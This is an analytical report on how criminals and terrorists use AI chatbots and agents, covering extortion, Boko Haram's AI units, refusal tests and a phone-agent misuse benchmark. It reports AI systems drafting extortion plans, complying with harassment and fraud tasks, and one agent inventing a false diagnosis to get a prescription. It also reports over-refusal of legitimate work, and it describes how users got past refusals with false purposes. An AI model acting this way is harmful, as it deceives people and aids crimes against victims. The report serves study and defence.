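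Most of these companies sell protection against hackers, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Some nevertheless reported less dramatic figures. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year before. Rapid7's total rose 41%, but the number of severe incidents stayed level, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that hackers with AI are overwhelming defenders. An increase in break-ins also does not necessarily mean that more extortion succeeds.

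Defenders are also limited by how much their staff can handle. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes security staff struggling with attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms all at once. A victim may therefore face a gang that holds the files and is slow to answer, with no expert free to help.

Extortion is also limited by victims' willingness to pay, which agents can do less about. Uren reports that a falling share of victims pay when the threat is to publish their data. He thinks crews linked to the INC and Lynx ransomware have responded by using AI to break into more companies, which makes up for fewer payments, while FulcrumSec has responded by trying to get more out of each victim. Breaking into more companies requires much more bargaining and collection, so crews that do this would run short of people sooner.

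People have probably become more of a bottleneck for some crews, though the evidence is thin and this may not last. Global Group's chatbot was already taking over part of the bargaining in 2025. Humans may keep collecting the ransoms for longer, if only because a criminal who gives that job to an agent has to trust it with the money.

### Threats against individuals

There is no documented case of an agent running the extortion of a private individual from start to finish. The closest is the 17-victim campaign, in which Claude drew up what Anthropic calls profit plans, which listed ways to make money from each theft. One option was to extort the people whose data the victim organisation had held. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, the plan was to approach an organisation's major donors one by one and threaten to reveal their donations. Anthropic doesn't report that the operator tried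 this.

Extortion crews have mostly gone after organisations, which can pay enough to justify the effort. If an agent can attack a company for about $25, much smaller ransoms might become worthwhile, but they would be harder to collect. Collecting $500 from each of a hundred people would bring in the same $50,000 as one company's ransom, but it would take a hundred conversations and payments. A crew too busy to collect one large ransom could not manage that without an automated channel.

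In threats between people who know each other, an agent would mainly add persistence and better wording. A former partner with private messages or photographs, for example, already has leverage and a way to contact the victim. An agent could also follow up for weeks without its operator having to think about the victim, which might make a cruel act easier to continue. This is a projection. Researchers have tested phone agents on harassment tasks, but harassment becomes coercion only when it comes with a demand.

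A threat of violence works only if the victim believes someone can carry it out. An agent could send the shop owner a message about broken windows, but the gang's local reputation would do more to make the owner believe it than anything the agent could write. A lone operator without such a reputation might try to have the agent hire a tasker, but the evidence that agents can get people to do even harmless errands is weak.

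### Political demands

There is also no documented case of an agent making or negotiating a political demand for a terrorist group. D'Amato and colleagues judged that terrorists have made little use of agents so far. The extortion cases are only a partial guide to how terrorists might use them later.

Data theft would be the easiest part of criminal extortion to adapt for political coercion. The 17-victim campaign and the Mexican break-ins both reached government bodies, and someone holding a government's files could demand a prisoner's release instead of Bitcoin. They could also make the threat credible by sending a sample to prove they have the files.

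A group that threatens an attack has no such sample to send. Governments judge the threat by what the group has done before and whether it has people and weapons, and an agent can't create any of these by writing messages. An agent could help an unknown group send many more threats, but if most turned out to be empty, the next would be less believable. Empty threats can still do harm, because the police may have to respond before they know which ones are real.

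When the demand is political, the extorter needs compliance instead of money, and compliance may be harder to get. A company can pay a ransom quietly after a few executives agree. Freeing a prisoner or withdrawing troops is usually public and needs the consent of many officials, who may worry that giving in will invite more demands. An agent that bargains better seems unlikely to make their consent much easier to get.

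Many terrorist attacks don't fit Nozick's definition of coercion, because they come with no demand that anyone could meet. The attackers may want to kill, to frighten or to win followers. Mistakes like JADEPUFFER's would matter less to them, because losing the encryption key ruins an extortion but not an attack meant only to destroy data.

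## Planning violence, and what a plan leaves undone

Extortion fails if the victim won't pay. Most terrorist attacks don't need the victim's cooperation, but much more of the work is physical, and an AI model can't quickly test that work and try again. A good plan may therefore help a would-be attacker less than working code helps a thief.

### Having a plan and being able to carry it out

Many people think of sailing across the Atlantic. Far fewer have a plan that sets out the route, season, supplies and order of tasks. Fewer still could make the crossing, which takes a boat, money, weeks of free time, practice in bad weather and the nerve to leave harbour. A chatbot can now write a decent plan in a minute, but few more people will cross the ocean because of it.

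D'Amato and colleagues sort malicious use of AI agents into the same three stages, and a claim that AI "helps terrorists" could refer to any of them. For example, Islamic State supporters in one online chat server discussed having chatbots write code for an attack. The supporters shared no code, as Broekaert and Clarke point out in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, so they had an idea and perhaps the start of a plan.

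Carrying out a plan also takes tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Broekaert and Clarke distinguish this from explicit knowledge, such as a manual, a distinction they borrow from the terrorism researcher Brian Jackson. Michael Kenney considers practical experience far more valuable to terrorists than technical instructions, and Islamic State's experience in the Iraqi city of Mosul supports his view. The group's weapons got worse towards the end of the battle there in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Any written instructions the engineers left behind were evidently not enough to maintain the weapons' quality.

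Language models learn mostly from text, so they pass on explicit knowledge most easily. But a conversation can also replace some practice because, unlike with a printed manual, the user can describe what went wrong and ask for a likely cause.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Fighters in northeast Nigeria seem to have used chatbots in this way for years. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of AI use by Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, who named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools.

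Before an operation, members asked chatbots about planning, captured equipment and faulty weapons. During it they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards what had gone wrong. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that one former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If that is right, the chatbots spared the group some of the dangerous practice through which it would otherwise have gained tacit knowledge.

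Both factions set up dedicated AI units behind the front line. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. The units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit and got answers back the same way.

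Foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, trained selected commanders and supplied laptops. Around 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users looked for a way round it, asked their trainers for help or moved to another account. A unit with its own staff, equipment and training can also survive the loss of any one member, whereas Islamic State lost its skill in Mosul when its engineers died.

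Former members said that AI had given them more powerful explosives and better coordinated attacks. Juelich's study doesn't measure the size of these gains and, according to HSToday, doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the study, which says that several AI-assisted improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have. The cautious version fits the evidence better, because interviews can establish that fighters credit AI with an improvement, but not how they would have fared without it. One man said that after 60 of 200 fighters died in an attack, the group learned from AI to send smaller forces, but it might have learned this from the losses alone.

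### How far to trust the testimony

Published accounts disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. The Washington Examiner, which spoke to Juelich, dates them to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but those may be the dates of the events the interviewees described. ASIS International says the AI use in the study is mainly from 2024, and ADF Magazine, which covers African security, says the interviewees were last involved with the groups that year. HSToday, however, reports that former members described training sessions as late as 2025, so some may have left later than the others or heard about those sessions from friends.

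The dates matter because the models of 2024 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the same units could now get better advice. AI companies say their safeguards have also improved a great deal since then, so the units might get less advice. Juelich's study does not assess whether the group's methods would still work.

Former fighters may also exaggerate to please a researcher, or play down their own part by crediting a machine. Because the factions restricted access, some may be repeating what they heard from others. However, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, who were more likely than ordinary fighters to have seen the tools in use. Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and says in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk "still requires a lot of trust building". About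 two interviews per person also gave some chance to catch contradictions.

The AI companies could check parts of the story against their own account records. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it designs its systems to refuse requests related to weapons and violence, and that it can disable accounts and work with the police. Anthropic said that its safeguards "are built to refuse dangerous requests", including requests about explosives. As published, neither reply addresses whether Boko Haram got past the safeguards.

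Even if every interviewee told the truth, 27 people from one conflict can't show how common the practice is elsewhere. Juelich infers that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too, because it runs its provinces as one network. That seems likely.

### Plots in 2025

Outside organised groups, the evidence comes mostly from police investigations and trials. Broekaert and Webber's *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025) describes a "notable rise" that year in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. Plotters in their database used AI to learn, picture an attack in advance and get step-by-step guidance. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) lists attacks and foiled plots involving AI in the US, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria.

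These cases vary widely in how far the person got. In Pirkkala, Finland, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto and then stabbed classmates at school. In Vienna, police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser on suspicion of planning attacks on the Israeli embassy and a mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. A list of "AI-enabled plots" could include both cases, even though the Vienna suspect may not have got beyond the idea.

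Part of the rise in cases probably reflects the growth in everyday AI use. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, predicted that AI would turn up in more investigations simply because more people were using it every day, often instead of a search engine. Nearly every recent plotter has presumably used a phone too, but that doesn't show that phones make plotters more capable. Comparing how far plotters got with and without AI would be more informative. Wells examined three cases from the first half of 2025 and found none in which AI had provided a capability that would have been hard to get another way.

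There may also be many more cases than anyone has counted. Broekaert and Clarke note that many foiled plots never become public, and that researchers rarely see the full details of those that do. Prosecutions lag behind events by months or years.

In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the charity Tech Against Terrorism gives a broader tally of more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The death toll includes everyone who died in attacks where AI played some part, and many of them might have died without it.

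### A test of 27 models

Tech Against Terrorism has also measured what chatbots are willing to tell a would-be attacker. Its researchers put requests drawn from real terrorist activity to 27 models and graded almost 2,500 responses, or roughly 90 per model. They compared the answers with what a competent person could gather from the web in a similar amount of time. Around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond that. (This is a share of the answers, not of the models.)

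The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. Changing only the user's stated reason for asking, while leaving the technical content alone, raised the share of requests that models complied with from 17% to 42%.

Two of the models were open-weight models with their safety training removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model answered the same number of questions, these two account for about 7 percentage points of the 43% of responses that weren't full refusals.

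Hadley (2026), who directs Tech Against Terrorism and its test, calls the results a lower bound in *Guardrails Under Test*. The researchers asked each question once, in English, and didn't press a model that refused, though a real user would. They covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on their list. Hadley told DW that having a "bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a manual.

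It seems right to treat the average as a lower bound on what persistent users could extract from these models. It could be too high or too low as an estimate of what most people encounter, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight, while the best-known chatbots are closed. Claude, which is closed, ranked among the safest, but so did Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so whether a model is open or closed doesn't by itself show how safe it is.

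Tech Against Terrorism's test graded text, so it also uses "uplift" in a narrower sense than the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, which measured what 153 beginners managed to do. Few of them finished the core tasks, even with unfiltered models. Someone may therefore still fail after a model gives them an answer that experts grade as useful.

### The case for a modest change

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI but expect it to change little about their attacks. Hadley fairly summarises their position as holding that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, that many feared uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have long preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

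CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, explains why terrorists are conservative about weapons. A group that tries a new weapon and fails may lose its members, its hiding places and its reputation with supporters, whereas a company whose new product fails loses money. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade because they already work well enough.

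Recent figures fit this view. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026) counted 74 extremist or grievance-based attacks and disrupted plots, 69% of which involved firearms. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 attacks in the European Union in 2025, including failed and foiled ones. Most attacks and plots there involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods, according to ASIS International. An attack by one person with an ordinary weapon needs little planning, so a better planner can't improve it much.

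Hadley agrees with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but draws a different conclusion. An open-weight model without safeguards is itself cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to monitor, so it is the kind of technology that terrorists like. This is a good argument that terrorists will adopt such models, but a weaker one that the models will make attacks worse, because an easily obtained tool may still not supply what an attacker lacks.

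Byman and Subrahmanian argue that what attackers lack is often something software can't provide. Many attacks collapse because of stress, inexperience, carelessness or poor logistics, and a plan on a screen leaves each of these largely untouched:

- **Stress.** The person still has to go through with it. People panic, freeze or change their minds, and advice given weeks earlier may not help.
- **Trust.** Members of a group have to rely on one another when any of them might talk to the police. A chatbot can't vouch for a stranger.
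- **Logistics.** Somebody has to find money, materials, transport and a place to keep things, and each of these gives a seller, a neighbour or a relative a chance to notice.

A lone attacker may gain more from a chatbot than this suggests, because using one doesn't require trusting a distant stranger who might be an informer. Islamic State used to rely on "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who coached sympathisers abroad over social media. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone actors now turn to chatbots for some of this support. But the chatbot's provider may keep a record of every question.

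Byman and Subrahmanian expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". They take this seriously because small improvements matter where lone attackers are already dangerous. One of their examples is a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon, so it is hard to say how much ChatGPT added.

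### Less time to change one's mind

A plan that contains nothing new could still make attacks more likely if AI produces it faster. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* argues that the slow work of researching methods and finding materials used to be a barrier, because it gave attackers time to reconsider and the authorities time to detect them. AI shortens that work, leaving less time for either.

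This may be the best reply to the claim that everything a chatbot offers is already on the internet, but it assumes that research was the slow part. If someone needs months to save money, find materials and work up the courage, saving a week of reading won't change the date of the attack by much. A few days could matter more for someone who already owns a weapon and is acting on a sudden grievance. Zoschak and Keneally found that 35 of the 74 American incidents ended as disrupted plots, so the time before an attack clearly matters a great deal to the police.

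AI may also give the authorities a new way to learn of a plot. In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but Broekaert and Clarke write that the company failed to act on them appropriately. British Columbia has said it will sue OpenAI for not reporting them. Before chatbots, the shooter might have done the same reading without any company noticing. But such a warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and there is none when a person runs an open-weight model at home.

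### Who gains most from a better plan

The two readings mostly concern different people, so they disagree less than they seem to. The obstacles Byman and Subrahmanian list apply particularly to untrained individuals. Boko Haram has already overcome many of those obstacles and, like similar groups, can use better advice. It has fighters, weapons, supply lines and commanders with years of experience, and its insurgency has killed about 43,000 people.

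Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the plan is sound and the attackers can carry it out, and that these two conditions are statistically independent.

| | Chance of a sound plan, without and with AI | Chance of carrying it out | Chance of success, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner | 20%, then 60% | 5% | 1%, then 3% |
| Experienced group | 60%, then 80% | 70% | 42%, then 56% |

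Measured as a ratio, AI helps the beginner more, tripling the beginner's chance of success while raising the group's by only a third. Measured in extra successful attacks per hundred attempts, it helps the group more, adding 14 compared with the beginner's two. Lone beginners can still add more attacks in total if there are enough of them. Dass expects AI to play some part in many more attacks, but doesn't expect it to produce many more attacks overall, or more "successful" ones.

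The example also suggests that AI would matter most if it helped beginners carry out their plans. Doubling a beginner's chance of carrying out a plan, from 5% to 10%, would double the number of successes, however good the plan already was. Chatbots mostly improve the plan, but an agent could, in principle, also carry out some of it.

### Chatbots so far

Nearly all of this evidence concerns chatbots that gave advice. The former Boko Haram members describe a unit member typing in a fighter's question, a commander receiving the answer and people doing everything else. The Finnish and Austrian teenagers also used a chatbot. Small Wars Journal suggests that AI is "automating operational planning" and decision-making in terrorist groups, but the Boko Haram account is more ordinary than that. Tech Against Terrorism found that models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational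 security, planning with agents and autonomous operations. But it tested only written answers, not tool use, so its results do not show that models helped as agents.

A report on AI agents by D'Amato and colleagues, from the counterterrorism research centre NCITE at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, distinguishes reflex agents, which respond to what they sense according to fixed rules, from goal-based agents, which choose steps towards a goal, and learning agents, which improve with experience. The distinction matters for counting cases, because a drone that follows fixed rules to hold its course might count as an agent in the broadest sense but hasn't planned anything.

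The report includes several case studies of malicious use but concludes that such use is still uncommon. A 2025 version concluded the same, and in it d'Amato and colleagues called the uses they forecast hypothetical. If terrorists rarely use agents, known cases should be rare, but their rarity could also partly reflect how little outsiders can see.

The May 2026 report also came out before consumer agents became a mass product that autumn. Wells points out that terrorists were slow to take up cryptocurrency partly because the general public was slow too. By the same reasoning, terrorists should become more familiar with agents now that millions of ordinary people have one. How soon this will show up in attacks is unclear. Broekaert and Clarke think it highly likely that agents will help Islamic State spread propaganda on a large scale. They are almost certain that more sympathisers will seek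 personal advice from chatbots on planning attacks, but they found no clear evidence that the group has adopted fully autonomous weapons.

NCITE's *Malevolent Creativity* (2025) describes two planned experiments on how agents and robots shape harmful ideas, the earliest stage of planning. The experiments vary how strongly people identify with a group and how justified they feel, and compare using AI to gather information, to plan and to come up with ideas. The results could show whether AI makes people's ideas more dangerous, but not whether anyone could carry them out.

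An agent could reduce logistics more than any other obstacle that Byman and Subrahmanian describe. It can compare prices, send messages and make bookings for weeks, and it might hire people for the physical steps. It can't calm its operator's nerves or give a beginner practical skill. It would also leave more traces than a chatbot does, since every purchase and booking creates a record with a shop, a bank or a carrier, though each company would see only one ordinary transaction.

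## Harmful plans made of harmless-looking steps

If an agent books a van for a robbery, the rental company sees a customer with a valid card, just as it would if the customer were moving house. The harm comes from the plan as a whole, so someone who checks the steps one at a time could approve all of them.

### Repetition, context and combination

Repeating a harmless step can make it harmful. One bad review of a shop is an opinion, even if it's unfair, but three hundred from invented customers could put the owner out of business. The last review is no worse than the first, so a checker has to count them, which is hard if they come from many accounts over several weeks.

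Context can also make a harmless step harmful. "See you at closing time" is a friendly message from a colleague, but a threat from a gang that demanded money the day before. To tell the two apart, a checker has to know who is writing to whom and what has already happened between them.

In a combination, the steps are different and do harm only together. Krook imagines an agent that helps its user rob a bank by hiring people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. Each job is lawful, so a checker could spot the robbery only by seeing the jobs together or by knowing the goal.

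Criminals divided jobs among themselves long before AI, often so that anyone who got caught could reveal little. An AI agent splits every goal into steps, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The model usually has more information about the plan than the companies that handle the individual steps, because it has the operator's instruction. It loses that advantage if the operator divides the job among separate agents.

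### A test on real phones

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents refuse harmful tasks, including tasks where the harm comes from repetition or context. The agents operate a phone through its screen, as a person would, so they can use functions that apps often don't offer to other software, such as direct messages and comments on livestreams. The model is shown the user's goal at every step, so a missing instruction can't explain a failure to refuse.

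Sun and colleagues count a task as misuse if and only if completing it would produce an outcome that violates at least one of a chosen set of legal rules. Using six laws and regulations and 34 official sources describing real violations, they wrote 144 tasks by hand and paired each with the rule it breaks. A language model then adapted the tasks to the functions of 27 everyday apps, and human reviewers kept 1,381 of the 2,400 results.

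This definition suits plans made of harmless-looking steps because it depends on the outcome rather than on how alarming the instruction sounds. But it also relies on legal rules to decide what is harmful. Those rules appear to be Chinese, and they forbid arguing against marriage and parenthood, and flaunting wealth to provoke comparison, among other acts. Many countries would treat both as free speech. The category that contains them makes up only 11.6% of the tasks, too few to account for the main results. The largest category is harassment and abuse, at 38.1%.

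The researchers used the tasks in three tests:

- **First response.** The agent saw the phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 prompts. The researchers recorded only whether it refused straight away.
- **Replay.** The agent worked through recorded screens for 144 tasks and had to match the recorded action at each step.
- **Real phone.** The agent carried out 50 of those tasks from start to finish in real apps, with up to 30 steps for each.

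On the real phones, a person had to approve each action before the phone carried it out. The researchers recorded but blocked any tap that would have done the harm, such as posting an abusive comment. A task therefore counted as completed if the agent attempted the harmful action. For bulk tasks such as mass reporting, two relevant actions were enough, so the results show that agents will start such a job but not whether they would continue for hundreds of rounds.

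### What the agents did

Five models took the real-phone test. AutoGLM-Phone and GUI-Owl are open-weight models, and the others are commercial.

| Model | Completed | Refused | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 48 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 7 | 0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 8B | 39 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 38 | 9 |

Gemini completed every one of the 50 tasks that it didn't refuse, so refusal was the only thing that stopped it. GPT-5.4 completed three, which shows that a capable commercial model doesn't have to comply.

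Sun and colleagues gave plain instructions without tricks for getting round safeguards, so a determined operator could probably get the commercial models to do more. But a provider might notice a customer who kept giving its model such tasks and close the account, and a test of single tasks can't show whether that would happen.

The speed and cost figures matter most when harm comes from repetition. A person took 78 seconds on average to do a task by hand. GUI-Owl took 58 seconds on hardware that a hobbyist might own, while Gemini took about 320 seconds and cost about $0.22 per task. A thousand tasks would take a person about 22 hours of tedious work. Gemini would take 89 hours on one phone and cost about $215, but its operator could do something else during that time.

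### Refusing partway

An agent may start a task and refuse later, when it has seen more. GPT-5.4 refused 37.9% of the prompts in its first response, but 76% of the tasks on a real phone. Gemini's refusal rate rose from 4.4% to 14%, and that of ByteDance's Seed from 7.5% to 20%. This may be because an instruction to comment on someone's posts looks milder when the agent is on the home screen than when it has the person's page open and an insult typed out.

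The rise in refusals is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The two percentages come from different sets of tasks, one of 1,381 and one of 50. Luck in choosing the 50 can't explain the whole rise. At a 38% refusal rate, GPT-5.4 would have refused about 19 of them, and chance would very rarely raise that to the 38 it did refuse. But in the replays, where it could also refuse at any step, it refused only 38.2% of 144 tasks. Some later refusals may have been missed, because a replay ends as soon as the agent departs from the recorded path.

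The effect of a late refusal depends on the kind of harm. If an agent is told to send ten abusive messages and refuses at the sixth, it has already sent five. If the steps cause harm only when combined, refusing the last one may prevent all of the harm, unless the operator can do that step by hand. Reviewing the whole plan before the agent starts would avoid half-finished harm, if the reviewer could see the harm that early.

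Agents are poor at stopping in time even when the user means well. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact or a broken tool. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 got fewer than half.

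Some agents acted first and declined afterwards. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat and reports that it can't rebook, leaving the user without a flight.

The best model in this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still completed 43 of the 50 misuse tasks. It was relatively good at noticing when a job had gone wrong, but this did little to make it refuse jobs that were harmful from the start. Liu and colleagues also found that knowing when to hold back is largely independent of how well a model solves tasks, so agents may not get better at it just by becoming more capable.

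### The weakness on fraud

Most of the commercial models mainly refused tasks that sounded nasty. In its first response, Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment and abuse tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks. For Seed, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. GPT-5.4 was again the exception, refusing 51.3% of harassment tasks and 41.7% of fraud tasks.

A request to insult somebody is visibly harmful, but a person committing fraud may only ask the agent to post a contact address or reply to people who want concert tickets. These steps are fraudulent because there are no tickets, and nothing on the screen shows that.

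In the replays, almost every model also completed more tasks in the fraud category than in any other, with GUI-Owl reaching 68% and Gemini 52%. Sun and colleagues explain that many scams consist of ordinary actions that agents practise regularly, such as sending a message. Mass reporting of a rival requires navigating several menus, and agents often got lost. Seed completed only 8.3% of tasks in the category that covers mass reporting, fake reviews and fake traffic.

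The difference in difficulty gives little lasting protection, because menus only slow down agents that are bad at using them, and agents are getting better at using apps. Fraud is likely to attract operators before the other categories do because its steps are easy, agents rarely refuse them, and it makes money directly.

### Judging a request and carrying it out

Many of the agents could recognise the tasks as harmful when asked. In the 144 replay tasks, Sun and colleagues changed only the user's request, which now asked whether the task was harmful and why. GPT-5.4 called 96.5% of them harmful. Qwen3.5-Plus, a large open-weight model, recognised 93.1%, although it had refused only 2.2% of the prompts. GUI-Owl recognised 68.8% and had refused none. It also judged all 144 ordinary tasks harmless, so it wasn't just calling everything harmful.

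The comparison slightly overstates the models' judgement, because asking whether something is harmful is itself a hint. Someone asked to proofread a letter may miss a fraud that they would notice if asked whether the letter was honest. But the hint can't fully explain Qwen's results, because the researchers rated most of its answers as also giving the right reason.

The researchers looked for a cause inside two small open-weight models. They found units that respond more strongly to harmful questions than to harmless ones. These units were much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge the same task. Strengthening them raised refusals from zero to roughly 60%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by only a few percentage points. Because changing the units also changed the behaviour, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone.

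They suggest that training on phone tasks may have weakened earlier safety training, or that what a model learns about refusing in conversation doesn't fully carry over to acting. The second idea fits what happened during their preparations, when they asked DeepSeek V3.2, another language model, to help fill in details for 100 of the harmful tasks. It refused so often that 71 of the results were useless.

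A simple remedy is to make the agent check whether its output is harmful before continuing. This raised Seed's refusals in the replays from 8.3% to 95.1%, but tasks took about 2.7 times as long. Adding a safety reminder to its standing instructions took less time but raised refusals to only 27.8%.

### The online doctor

In a separate case study, Sun and colleagues asked commercial models to buy products that are dangerous in combination. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all went ahead without refusing any step. GPT-5.4 had refused three-quarters of the 50 phone tasks, so a model with a high overall refusal rate can still fail to detect a dangerous combination.

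One product required a prescription. The user hadn't told Claude to lie, but Claude chose a false diagnosis, presented it to an online doctor, obtained the prescription and paid for the order. The researchers had enabled password-free payment.

The doctor was a qualified human checkpoint. But a doctor's job is to decide whether a patient needs a medicine, and according to the invented history, this patient did. The danger came from the other purchases, which the doctor had no reason to know about.

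The case shows that an agent can add its own deception to a plan to get past an obstacle, but a single case can't show how often agents would do this. Sun and colleagues state that they didn't interact with anyone who hadn't consented, which is hard to reconcile with deceiving a doctor unless the doctor had agreed to take part in some way.

### Newer models

The phone study used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the leading companies have since released stronger ones. Not all newer models refuse more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports tests of the model as an agent that writes code or operates a computer. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared, and it helped more often with harmless security work and with work that could serve either attackers or defenders.

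Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so misuse would be harder in those products than in the tests. In long conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5 did, but it did worse on tracking people and on influence operations. An influence campaign does harm through repetition, and each of its posts might be lawful.

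Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did in Anthropic's coding tests related to hacking, but it turns down more legitimate ones too. It also tends to raise concerns earlier, for example by asking what a program is for before writing it.

Both results suggest that a model's general willingness to help accounts for much of its refusal rate. A model that only becomes more cautious will refuse more honest work as well as more crimes. To refuse more crimes and less honest work, it has to get better at telling them apart, which is difficult when both involve the same steps.

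### People as steps

An agent can also give a step to a person. Krook argues that these "taskers" give agents every physical ability a human has, including driving, carrying things and dealing with people face to face. They can also tell an agent what they sense, such as whether food smells bad. Most earlier writers assumed that agents would need advanced robots for physical work.

AI agents have posted jobs for people on the site RentAHuman, including taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting a food product and assessing the quality of a high school in Haiti. The site relies on cryptocurrencies and discloses little about how it operates.

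The jobs on that list are harmless, and jobs for a criminal plan could look just as harmless. Krook describes a terrorist attack that an agent has broken into five errands for different people, all of them legal. Someone who receives one of the errands would have no way of knowing about the others. (Whether such a person is guilty of anything is a separate legal question.)

Unlike a website, a tasker can become suspicious. People ask what a job is for, tell their friends about odd customers and sometimes call the police. They also sometimes fail to turn up. If a plan needs five taskers, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing the job properly, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the plan were split into ten jobs, each tasker would know less about it, but the chance that all ten do their jobs properly would be only about 11%. The agent could hire spares, but each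 would be another possible witness.

A plan that uses hired people, or taskers, faces a trade-off between secrecy and reliability that a plan carried out only by software mostly avoids. Krook treats taskers mainly as a way to extend an agent's reach, but they also bring back some of the trust and logistics problems that Byman and Subrahmanian described in terrorist groups.

### Violence ordered online

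Criminal networks already hire strangers over the internet to commit violence, without using AI agents. Europol has warned since 2024 that they recruit teenagers through social media and messaging apps, a trade it calls "violence as a service". The person who wants the attack stays far away, while a young, replaceable recruit takes the physical and legal risk.

That trade resembles Krook's scenario in the distance between the person who gives the order and the person who acts. But a teenager whom a gang pays to hurt someone knows that it is a crime, even though they may not know who is paying or why, while the errand-runners in Krook's example don't know they are helping to commit one. An agent that hires someone to collect a parcel needs only a plausible description and a payment, while an agent that recruits an attacker has to find someone willing and keep them willing until the attack.

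Agents might do some of a recruiter's work, such as sending first messages, answering questions and arranging payment. Krook adds that language models can be persuasive, and cites the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told his AI companion that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. It replied "I'm impressed", and later encouraged him when he had doubts. He reached the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow before his arrest. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted.

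The chatbot in Chail's case encouraged him but did not recruit him. Nobody had given it the goal of finding an attacker, and Chail brought the plan to it. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo writes that the chatbot reinforced beliefs Chail already held. Neither Yeo nor Krook describes an agent that recruited or hired a person for an act of violence, so such recruitment remains a projection.

Yeo would prevent it by forbidding agents to make first contact with people for any purpose. Nobody would then have to work out what an agent's operator intends. But the rule would also outlaw useful services, such as the calls Gemini already makes to American businesses for its users. Operators who run their own agents could ignore the rule unless social media companies and phone networks learned to recognise and block such agents.

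### A false purpose

An agent generally can't verify the purpose its operator gives. In the Aur0ra case, the hackers got Cursor's agent to carry out hundreds of malicious operations by falsely claiming that the tasks were part of a simulation, according to Reuters' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026).

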